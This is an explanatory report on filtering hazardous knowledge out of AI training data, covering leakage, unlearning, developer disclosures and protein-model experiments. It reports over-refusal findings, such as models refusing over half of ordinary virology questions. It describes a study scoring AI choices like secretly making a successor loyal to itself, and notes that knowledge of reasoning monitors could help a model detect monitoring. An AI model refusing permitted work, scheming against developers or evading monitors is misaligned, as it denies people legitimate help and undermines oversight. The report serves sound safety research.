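Some apparent inferences turn out to be ordinary learning from overlooked text. Rathi and Radford recount how OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents in 2019 and found that, with suitable prompts, the model could produce basic French. It had learned this from French phrases quoted in some of the English documents, one of them introduced with the words "like they say in French". To remove all the French by filtering documents, OpenAI would have had to delete many English pages to remove a few words from each.

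A language may be unusually easy to learn from fragments, because the same words and grammar recur throughout it and each French phrase teaches something about the others. A missed sentence about one laboratory method is less likely to teach a model a different method, although it could reveal the one it describes.

Filtering can also leave traces outside the documents. *SciTBERT* (2026), a paper on scientific language models with a date limit, describes one in the tokeniser, the program that splits text into pieces before a model reads it. Tokenisers usually keep common words whole and break up rare ones. If developers build the tokeniser from all their text and apply the date limit only afterwards, terms that became common after that date will still be kept whole or nearly whole. The same could happen with terms from a hazardous subject. This trace reveals very little, perhaps only that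 a string of letters is a common term, but a document filter would never find it.

### Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on text from before a certain date is an unusually broad test of omission. Its developers try to leave out everything the world has learned since, and anyone can check whether later knowledge appears. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model, described in *Introducing talkie*, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They used a classifier to remove documents with signs of later origin.

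The filter let some later text through. When someone asked who was president of the United States in 1936, the model named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal programme. It could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so his name alone could have been a lucky guess, but the names of the laws could not. Levine and colleagues blame imperfect filtering. Old books often carry modern introductions or footnotes, and some modern documents have the wrong date.

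Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a model called TypewriterLM and compared it with talkie and several others. They took historical events from Wikipedia timelines covering 1700 to 2025 and asked each model what each event was and when it happened. An answer passed the strict test if it gave the right year and some correct information beyond the question. The lenient test did not require the year.

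| Model | Parameters | Last year of text | Earlier events recalled (strict) | Later events recalled (strict) | Later events recalled (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Measured leakage is very low, but the models are also bad at recalling events they were supposed to learn about. A model that recalls 6% of permitted history would probably recall little of any history that leaked. Talkie scored zero on the strict test for later events even though it can name New Deal laws, so testing a model on a list of events can miss leaks that would show up in its answers to direct questions.

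Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the other about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications in long-running series. The library catalogue recorded the year each series began, so later volumes passed the date filter. A hazard filter that relied on a journal's subject label could let hazardous articles through in a similar way.

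Training such a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to grade talkie's answers and to converse with it, and they acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour. An earlier version wrote in modern listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting every answer in their training examples to words from a passage written before 1914 and a short list of grammatical words. A developer who filters pretraining data and then trains the model on answers from an unfiltered model could bring back some of what the filter removed.

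There is much less evidence about rediscovery. Levine and colleagues tested models trained on pre-1931 text on Python programming problems, with a few example programs in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem. Every correct solution was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that shifts each letter five places forward, and talkie changed a plus sign to a minus sign to produce the function that shifts them back. This suggests some grasp of inverse operations, but the prompt supplied nearly everything else. Models trained on modern web text did far better, although the old-text models improved slowly as they got larger.

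The models also seem poor at predicting later events. When Levine and colleagues measured how well talkie predicted short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, its predictions got worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. Levine and colleagues also repeat a still unanswered question from the AI researcher Demis Hassabis: could a model trained on text up to 1911 discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915?

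These models are too weak for their failures to be reassuring. On a set of difficult school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 27.9%, about the same as GPT-2. The supply of old text also limits how capable such models can become. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far less capable than the systems that developers now worry about.

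### Answers supplied in the prompt

The open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues is the most direct experiment on knowledge that a user or a search tool supplies. They took 1,000 abstracts from the proxy biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be answerable by an expert without help, and hard for a non-expert unless they had the abstract, which would make them trivial. Each model answered the questions twice, "closed-book" with only the question and "open-book" with the abstract in the prompt.

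The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered model, because they could find the facts they lacked in the supplied text. Models with circuit breaking, whether filtered or not, resisted answering even when the text contained the answer. But none of the defences worked when the researchers first retrained the models on the proxy papers and then supplied the abstracts.

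As a side effect of circuit breaking, a model may be unable to explain a virology abstract to a hospital technician, because the defence works by making the model bad at processing such text.

Because a filtered model can use material it is given to read, a company could also give trusted users a separate database of dual-use material, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. A hospital's virologists could then use the same model as everyone else, without a second training run, but the company would need to protect the database.

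Anyone who had the abstract could easily answer the questions, so the test doesn't show whether a model can combine a passage with its own general knowledge to do something the reader couldn't. A stronger model would presumably be better at that.

### Stronger reasoners

No published study appears to have measured inference leakage in a leading AI system, though by late 2026 such systems were deriving new results in mathematics. The largest models in the deduction tests had 31 billion parameters, and the filtered models in the open-book test had 6.9 billion. The cleanest measurement would compare two leading systems, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, which would require two of the most expensive training runs in the world.

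Most of the evidence from smaller models suggests that leakage grows with capability, since newer models combine facts more reliably and GPT-4 made better use of scattered hints than GPT-3.5. However, Wu and colleagues found that three of their four unlearning methods worked better on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters than on models of about 1.5 billion. They suspect that larger models better capture the connections between facts, so removing one fact also weakens those that support it. If so, unlearning might become more thorough as models grow, but results from models of 1 to 8 billion parameters are a poor basis for predicting what would happen in a leading system.

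Success in mathematics may also overstate the risk in biology. A theorem follows from its axioms, and a computer can check the proof without outside information. But the best temperature for growing a particular cell culture depends on the cells, so a system that lacks the measurement has to guess or run the experiment. Cybersecurity is closer to mathematics because a program's code largely determines what it does. A system that reasons well about code might find a flaw that no training document described, so filtering out text about hacking probably achieves less than filtering out text about virology.

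Even in biology, a good reasoner could reduce the number of experiments someone has to run, but none of these tests measures by how much.

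## Useful abilities lost with the hazardous knowledge

How much useful ability a model loses depends mostly on how much knowledge the developer leaves out. Removing one method for altering a virus would make the hospital's assistant almost no less useful, but removing virology would deprive it of a subject that the laboratory uses every day. Removing more may also add little protection. When Shilov and colleagues extended their Wikipedia filter from biology to medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the model became hardly any worse at biology but lost far more of its knowledge of the three neighbouring subjects.

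Even when a developer knows exactly which knowledge to leave out, filters remove some harmless material and miss some hazardous material.

### Precision and recall

Two rates describe a filter's mistakes:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{hazardous documents removed}}{\text{all documents removed}}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{\text{hazardous documents removed}}{\text{all hazardous documents}}$$

A filter with low precision throws away useful text, and one with low recall lets hazardous text through. Developers can usually raise precision only by lowering recall, and vice versa.

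Shilov and colleagues criticise the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* for having only 44% precision at 98% recall and removing over 8% of the training data. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, reports this precision and recall in its appendix for the keyword blocklist alone, without the neural network that forms the second stage. The blocklist alone also removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, so all three figures describe the same filter.

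The middle column below assumes that the blocklist is as accurate on the whole training corpus as on the test set. The last column uses a different estimate of how many documents contain proxy knowledge.

| Per million documents | Test-set precision | Neural network's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 84,200 | 84,200 |
| Proxy documents removed | 37,100 | 9,400 |
| Harmless documents removed | 47,100 | 74,800 |
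| Proxy documents missed | 700 | 200 |

The assumption behind the middle column is almost certainly wrong. Precision falls when the target is rare, and about 36% of the test documents contained proxy knowledge. The middle column implies that nearly 4% of ordinary web pages contain it, which seems far too high. When O'Brien and colleagues had the neural network review the flagged documents and removed only those it rated at least 50% likely to contain proxy knowledge, the share of the corpus removed was 0.94%. If the network was right, the blocklist's precision was about 11%, and the blocklist alone removed about eight harmless documents for every one that contained proxy knowledge.

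The recall figure is doubtful too. The test set consisted mainly of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and the team chose its web pages from those the blocklist had already flagged. The test therefore couldn't measure how many relevant web pages the blocklist misses, and the last row of the table may be much too low.

O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure the filter's accuracy on the real corpus, but they think its false-positive rate is probably high. They published random samples of what the two-stage filter removed from the final phase of training. The samples include a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting code from being copied. They also include a study of patients with hepatitis B and a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease. Precision counts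 every wrongly removed document equally, even though losing thousands of papers like the hepatitis study might matter to a hospital and losing the basketball article would not.

A developer might accept low precision to get high recall. Rathi and Radford tried this with medical text, filtering out between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Once the models were large enough, the more aggressive filters gave a better trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge, presumably because a large model can learn a harmless subject from what remains. But these filters also made the models worse at everything. When the researchers corrupted some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made a good filter much less effective, but it affected a poor filter less.

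### Damage from unlearning

Unlearning can damage abilities the model already has, even though it doesn't discard any training text. Shankar and colleagues list interference with retained knowledge among the basic problems of the most common unlearning methods.

Models tend to lose the most ability in subjects close to the hazardous one. REX, for example, lowered Qwen3.5's scores mostly in biology and health. The damage was much greater when Wang and colleagues made Gemma 4 unlearn every supporting fact they had found, which destroyed most of its knowledge of nearby facts.

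Some methods also make a model less fluent. In tests by Ataee and Triantafillou, RMU reduced fluency on hazardous text but not on general text. O'Brien and colleagues did not test a defence called TAR, partly because earlier studies had found that it made models noticeably less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

A harmless question can also contain words from the forget domain. In the clearest recent count, Lee, Han and Yun found that refusal training made their model refuse more than half of a set of ordinary virology questions. No comparable count seems to exist for the main unlearning methods, but they may well have the same problem, since a forget set of virology papers contains much harmless virology.

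### Filtering toxic text

Developers were filtering insults and hate speech out of training data, with mixed results, long before they worried about virology. According to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a 2023 study by Shayne Longpre and others found that filtering toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects.

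Li and colleagues (a different group from the makers of WMDP) suspected that a model needs to have seen a good deal of toxic text before developers can suppress toxicity cleanly. A network represents many concepts as directions in its activations, and it has more concepts than independent directions, so some have to overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

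where each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another concept's. Pushing a model away from a highly entangled concept also disturbs the concepts that overlap with it. In a tiny network with 12 patterns to represent and only four dimensions, a pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

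They then trained models of about a billion parameters on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 for the models' responses to test prompts. Steering means shifting a model's activations away from toxicity while it writes. Preference training means training a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Training data | No treatment | Prompt asking for respectful text | Weak steering | Preference training |
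|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.4 | 32.1 | 36.3 | 38.9 |
| 10% toxic | 49.5 | 29.1 | 16.3 | 27.5 |

The model trained on toxic text was worse than the clean model without treatment but better after every treatment in the table. The benefit was small after ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, where the clean model scored 39.3 and the model trained on toxic text scored 37.6 (lower is better). The benefit generally levelled off or shrank when toxic text made up more than about 10% of the data. Weak steering hardly affected how well either model predicted ordinary text.

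The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 46% of harmful requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the other model. But strong steering also made the other model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text, so some attacks may have failed because it was less coherent.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to avoid the dilemma by rewriting harmful text as well as filtering it. For instance, they turned a web page displaying a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. They also added refusal examples, moral lessons and a tag marking unsafe passages. Together, these measures cut the success rate of attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4%, although the model also refused harmless requests somewhat more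 often.

That improvement is weak evidence about the effect of filtering alone. To isolate that effect, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of the models that Maini and colleagues had trained, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The two had similar general abilities. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and it was much easier to manipulate with a prompt full of examples of compliance.

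### Knowledge and inclinations

Filtering therefore seems to work well for biology but badly for toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues propose that it can durably suppress precise knowledge from a small share of the documents, but not tendencies, which require no specific knowledge. For example, insulting someone takes only common words, and agreeing to a harmful request takes only a willingness to answer.

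The evidence so far mostly fits. The filtered biology models withstood long retraining on biology papers, whereas filtering gave the toxicity model from Maini and colleagues little protection. But the experiments differ in more than the kind of text removed. The biology models had 6.9 billion parameters and no instruction training, while the toxicity models were much smaller and had already learned to follow instructions. A fairer test would filter each kind of text from the training data of otherwise identical models.

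In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AI systems behaving badly. They removed most discussion of AI from the training data, along with text about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Their blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. For comparison, they used the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* with a slightly different final phase of training.

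The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an AI assistant two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can either make the successor share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the assistant. Tice and colleagues also trained models on unfiltered text plus invented documents about AIs in similar situations. These documents made up about 1% of the data. They wrote none for the questions in the last column.

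| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Filtering clearly changed an inclination here, so the hypothesis is too strong if it means that filtering never does. However, the unfiltered model chose good conduct only slightly more often than the 50% expected from choosing at random. The extra stories of misaligned AIs removed that slight preference on the questions with matching documents but made no difference on the others. The results also show only which action a model picks in a short written scenario, not what it would do as an agent with real tools.

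Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. After further training to follow instructions and refuse unsafe requests, the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, similar to the result for toxicity. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, as Li and colleagues had found.

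The hypothesis probably holds in a weaker form. Filtering can shift a model's inclinations, but there is little evidence that this provides a lasting safeguard, and showing the model good conduct may be more effective. Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering precise information about AI oversight, such as how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. This information is knowledge in the hypothesis's sense, and a model could use it to work out when it is being monitored.

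Filtering out knowledge can also make a useful tendency, such as refusal, less precise. Rathi and Radford found that models refused indiscriminately after document filtering, but not after token removal.

### Why cybersecurity is harder to separate

Virology has its own vocabulary, so a list of words can find most of the relevant papers, though it also catches many harmless ones. A page that mentions "phlebovirus" and "reverse genetics" is almost certainly about viruses, and a programmer or a historian will rarely need it. Somebody can also know a lot of general biology, such as how cells divide or how plants make sugar, without knowing how to work with a dangerous virus.

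Cybersecurity has its own vocabulary too, but its central skill is understanding what a program does when it receives unexpected input. Suppose a program sets aside space for a name of 16 letters and a user types 40. A good programming teacher will explain that the extra letters can overwrite other data in memory. A student needs to know this to fix the bug, but an attacker can use it to break into the program. Removing every explanation of such errors would leave an assistant that writes unsafe code and can't say what is wrong with it.

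Filters have trouble recognizing hazardous code for much the same reason they have trouble recognizing toxic text. A toxic sentence may contain only familiar words, and an attack on a program consists largely of ordinary code. Even a published repair can reveal the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old version of the program with the new one.

A capable model could find many security flaws by reading code, so a broad cybersecurity filter might greatly reduce its programming ability and still prevent little misuse. Developers can more easily remove narrower material, such as working attack programs or instructions for particular hacking tools, while keeping ordinary programming material. No published study appears to have measured how much either kind of filter would reduce programming ability.

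### Who bears the cost

Some of the people who lose the most are those who work to prevent the harm. The WMDP biology questions cover viral vectors, modified viruses that researchers use to carry genes into cells for vaccines and gene therapy. Even a perfectly precise filter would remove papers on these vectors, because the benchmark counts the topic as hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues used the existing benchmark as their target and left open where a real developer should draw the line between acceptable and hazardous knowledge.

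Clinicians are more likely to suffer from a filter's mistakes. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist includes "immunosuppressive therapies", "microcephaly" and "elvitegravir", a drug for HIV. Two blocked terms are enough to flag a document, so the filter could easily catch a doctor's notes on treating an HIV patient after a transplant. Security staff need to understand attacks to repair systems and recognise intrusions, so a broad cybersecurity filter would remove knowledge they use daily.

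Filtering may harm patients in another way, because a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still answer questions about it. When asked about dry lips, one of the filtered models that Rathi and Radford trained answered fluently that they could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A refusal would be safer, and a frightened patient can't easily tell that the model has almost no medical knowledge.

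Rathi and Radford concede that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, and they suggest giving trusted users a fully capable version of the model. This would help a large hospital or a government laboratory. It would probably do less for a student, a small clinic or a volunteer who maintains free software, since they may find it harder to prove they can be trusted. The trusted version may also be less capable if it is taught the missing subject only after pretraining. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that this may not work as well as including the subject from the start.

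### What standard benchmarks miss

Filtering studies often report little or no loss on standard benchmarks, but a small change in an average can hide a large loss in one subject. MMLU covers 57 subjects. If a model's score in virology fell from 50% to the 25% expected from guessing, and nothing else changed, the average across subjects would fall by less than half a point. Models often differ by that much for no obvious reason, so the loss would be easy to miss.

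Filtering may also damage knowledge in subjects that researchers leave out of their tests. To check whether filtering had harmed acceptable biology knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used the high-school and college biology parts of MMLU. They excluded virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the proxy questions. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model kept its general knowledge of biology. But a hospital laboratory works mostly in the overlap, where a low score could equally mean that the filter had succeeded or that the assistant had become useless.

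When Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI, the average over seven benchmarks fell only from 0.49 to 0.48, but the score on a test of how well models handle individual letters fell from 0.33 to 0.28. There is no obvious reason why removing text about AI should harm this ability, and with a single training run for each version, the difference could easily be chance.

Weak models lack expert knowledge even without filtering, so tests on them can't measure how much of it a filter would remove from a stronger model. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, would have been of little use to a vaccine researcher. A leading model might lose far more from the same filter, because it would otherwise have learned far more from the removed papers, though it might also make up the loss from other sources.

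Multiple-choice questions also don't test most of what people ask an assistant to do. A technician may want it to read a long protocol, notice a missing control and explain why the results make no sense. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may change a model's behaviour in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure. The hospital would learn more by giving a sample of its laboratory's real questions to a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one, and asking its own virologists to grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

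## Released models trained on filtered data

Most hospitals will pay for access to a language model or download one with open weights rather than train their own, so they have to rely on the developer's account of what it filtered out of the training data. Language model developers give short accounts. Developers of biology models have been more open, partly because they can describe an exclusion by naming the viruses it covers.

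O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. None had given precise details of what it removed and how much, how it found the material, or how it judged the result.

### Disclosures by OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon

In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI states that it filtered the pretraining text for two open-weight models, of 117 and 21 billion parameters, to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from an earlier model, GPT-4o. The card contains no figure for how much text the filters removed and no description of how they recognise a hazardous document.

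Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a companion paper from OpenAI, that the company also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. They expected this to lower gpt-oss's biology scores, so they compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests and no such cut in its data. They used versions of both models that wouldn't refuse, since a refusal could look like ignorance. On biology, gpt-oss scored about as well as expected from its general ability.

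Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering brought no easy gains and that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But the comparison tests the effect of halving the biology data and doesn't separately estimate the effect of the hazard filter. Half of a large biology dataset probably still contains most of the facts in the whole, whereas a hazard filter is supposed to remove every document that contains a particular kind of fact. The two models also differ in other ways, unlike those compared in *Deep Ignorance*.

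Training an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data would have been expensive. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, which would cost more than $8 million at $4 per chip-hour. The smaller one took a little over a tenth as many, so an unfiltered version of it might have cost about $900,000, roughly twice the value of the computing contract behind *Deep Ignorance*.

Without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, it is hard to tell how the filter affected the other results in the model card. OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology, and its safety advisers concluded that this version didn't reach the company's threshold for high capability. The filter may have contributed to that, or the model may have been too weak even without it. The released model also did nearly as well as o3, one of OpenAI's best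 models at the time, on a test of realistic health conversations. That result is more reassuring for a hospital's doctors than for its virologists, whose questions are closer to what the filter targets. OpenAI also taught the models to search the web, where they may find some of what the filter removed.

In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google describes "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data for these open-weight models, intended to make harmful output less likely. Google's policies on harmful output cover hate speech, sexually explicit material, personal information, instructions for harmful activities, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Most of these categories concern a model's behavior more than precise scientific knowledge, and the evidence that filtering durably changes behavior is mixed.

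Google gave Gemma 3 a streamlined set of safety evaluations, reasoning that thorough tests of a more capable model often provide enough assurance about a weaker one. This may be a sensible way to judge whether a release is safe, but it can't isolate the effect of filtering the training data.

A study of protein models cites Meta's Llama 3 models as an example of filtering in production. Anthropic's researchers have published much more about filtering. Chen and colleagues reported the accuracy of several filters and the effect of the best one, but they trained a model specially for that experiment, so their figures don't describe any released version of Claude.

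Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model in December 2026. The launch announcement reports Ergo's coding scores, speed and cost but doesn't mention hazardous training data (Amazon, 2026). Coding scores don't show whether a model lacks hazardous knowledge of biology. Amazon promotes open weights as a way for customers to run a model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data, but customising a model can also restore knowledge that its developer filtered out.

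### Hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published an unusually direct measurement of how filtering affected a released model. It released the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 with open weights and about 3 trillion parameters. AsiaOne reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) that the company announced the model and the limits on its hacking ability together. Constantin explains in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. The company didn't want the release to extend what freely available models could do.

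Moonshot tested several models on exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model:

$$\frac{90.5-81.0}{90.5-33.3}\approx 0.17$$

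Moonshot achieved its aim in the sense that its model scored lower than DeepSeek's, which it would have outscored without the cuts. But the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, and an attacker can download DeepSeek's higher-scoring model instead.

The effect was probably small partly because Moonshot filtered late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, so the filtering seems to have come too late to affect what K3 had already learned. Rathi and Radford found that filtering works much less well when it starts partway through training. Much of the extra training was also practice at tasks, including coding. A model that gets better at writing and debugging software will probably get better at finding flaws in it, even if the model is never trained on descriptions of attacks.

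Moonshot's comparison goes further than anything O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025, because it shows how the company judged success. The scores don't show how much material Moonshot removed or how much further training it would take to close the gap. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, the only public details are what the filtering targeted, where the filters came from and that some datasets were cut by half. No developer of a leading language model appears to have published all the details that O'Brien and colleagues looked for.

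Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some details of their filtering secret, since a full list of removed documents would direct people to hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they filtered out as a precaution. They still published how much data they removed, how the filter was designed and how a matching model trained on unfiltered data scored, so developers can report these details without releasing the documents.

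### Viruses left out of biology models

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden parts of the chain, much as a language model learns to predict words. Biologists use these models to estimate the effects of a mutation or design new proteins. The models are usually small and have open weights, so developers have little control over them after release.

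*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study published in October 2026 by Aaron Maiwald and colleagues, describes data filtering as the usual safeguard for these models. Evo 2, a DNA model, had no training data from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, had no training data on a large set of viral proteins.

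Both exclusions had the intended effect. Evo 2's developers found that it predicted the DNA of the excluded viruses poorly. ESM3-open's developers found that it had become substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins. An earlier study of Evo 2 found that further training could improve some of the abilities its developers had tried to limit, but nobody knows how much of the loss this recovered because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with.

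These exclusions are much easier to describe than a filter for hazardous text. Biologists label sequences by the organism they come from, so a developer can remove a whole group of viruses and state exactly which one. It is also easier to tell which users the exclusion affects. A vaccine researcher who studies one of those viruses will find the model much less useful, while a researcher who studies plant enzymes may not notice any difference.

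### An experiment with protein models of five sizes

Maiwald and colleagues trained their own models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of an existing protein model called ESM-2. At each size, they compared a model trained on the full collection of proteins with models trained on filtered versions. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect people.

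Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger ones, but barely changed their predictions for other proteins. The team also tested how closely each model's ranking of mutations by effect matched laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship. The table shows how much the score improved from the smallest model to the largest when the filter removed all viral proteins.

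| Proteins tested | Improvement, unfiltered | Improvement, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 |

As model size increased, the filtered models improved almost as much as the unfiltered ones on ordinary proteins, but only about a third as much on viral proteins, so the gap on viral proteins widened. For mutations, the gap was statistically clear only in the two largest models.

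A third test measured how well the models predicted which distant parts of a protein's chain touch when the protein folds. In the largest model, filtering lowered accuracy on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points and raised it on other proteins by 0.6 points. Nothing comparable happened in the language experiments, where removing a subject usually lowered performance at least a little in neighbouring ones. Viral proteins and other proteins may have less in common than hazardous and harmless biology papers do.

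A narrow filter achieved much of the effect of a broad one. At 650 million parameters, removing 4.8% of the collection damaged viral predictions only about 60% more than removing 0.11%. When the team removed only some families of viruses, the model stayed nearly as good at the others, so it seems that these models need examples from a viral family to predict its proteins well and can't infer much from related families.

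Even so, a filtered model could regain some of the missing ability from permitted data. Maiwald and colleagues trained one further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, and it also got better at ranking viral mutations, closing about 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and remained ahead.

The averages depend heavily on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the largest model, they accounted for about three-quarters of the damage to viral predictions. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation scores had fallen. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best, so filtering had the most room to worsen those predictions. The experiment therefore gives less reason to expect a large effect on viruses that such models already predict badly.

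Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, and for less time than the original ESM-2. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when training stopped, so a longer run might show a larger effect.

Further training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. The most expensive recovery, for the model with 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost $47 to $79. The recovered models became slightly worse at other proteins. The team concluded that filtering suppresses these abilities selectively but isn't a robust safeguard by itself. They released neither the trained models nor the code for the further training.

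### Why text filters can look more durable

Co-author Stephen Casper described filtering much more confidently when *Deep Ignorance* came out. In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, he said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". *Deep Ignorance* itself is more cautious and describes the amount of further training as modest in absolute terms. The contrast with the protein result is striking because researchers at the UK AI Security Institute worked on both studies.

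Much of it comes from what each team used as a yardstick:

| | Text model | Largest protein model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 3 billion |
| Further training | 305 million tokens | At most 1.4 billion tokens |
| Computing cost | About $50 | $47 to $79 |
| Outcome | Scores on proxy questions still low | Performance almost fully restored |
| Text or sequences used | Specialist collection | Mostly public |

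Maiwald and colleagues calculated the $50. O'Brien and colleagues' 17 hours on two chips covered four training runs, so a single run takes roughly 10 chip-hours at $5 each, or about $50. An attack considered a severe test of a text filter therefore costs about as much as one considered a cheap way around a protein filter. The protein filter may even have withstood training on more tokens, although a token is a single amino acid for the protein model and a word or part of a word for the text model.

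O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with earlier safeguards, while Maiwald and colleagues compared the cost of recovering the filtered knowledge with an attacker's budget. Filtering can be ten times as durable as unlearning and still be cheap to reverse.

Cost doesn't fully explain the difference, though. Maiwald and colleagues treat $50 as roughly the cost of reversing the text filter, but O'Brien and colleagues' models still scored low after that much training, so the full cost is probably higher. Nobody has measured how much higher. The tests also differ, because the protein models had to recover general patterns in viral proteins, while the text models had to answer questions about specific facts, which take longer to learn.

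Access to data probably matters more than either. Most viral sequences are in public databases, already sorted by virus, so Maiwald and colleagues could reasonably leave the cost of finding them out of their estimate. Hazardous text is harder to collect. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. At that price, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing. But this estimate starts from the $200,000 spent on the WMDP benchmark, and much of that money went on exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need.

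Model size may add some protection. In the protein experiment, the cost of recovery rose roughly in proportion to size between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. If that continued, recovery would still cost less than $8,000 for a model a hundred times larger, which a well-funded group could easily afford. But the trend could easily change. Larger protein models needed a greater share of their pretraining tokens to recover, while the larger language models Rathi and Radford tested needed a smaller share.

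A hospital can't judge a model only by the description "trained on filtered data." The missing knowledge might be something that only a team with a rare collection of documents could restore, or something that anyone could restore with a public database and $80.

### Official guidance and controls on biological data

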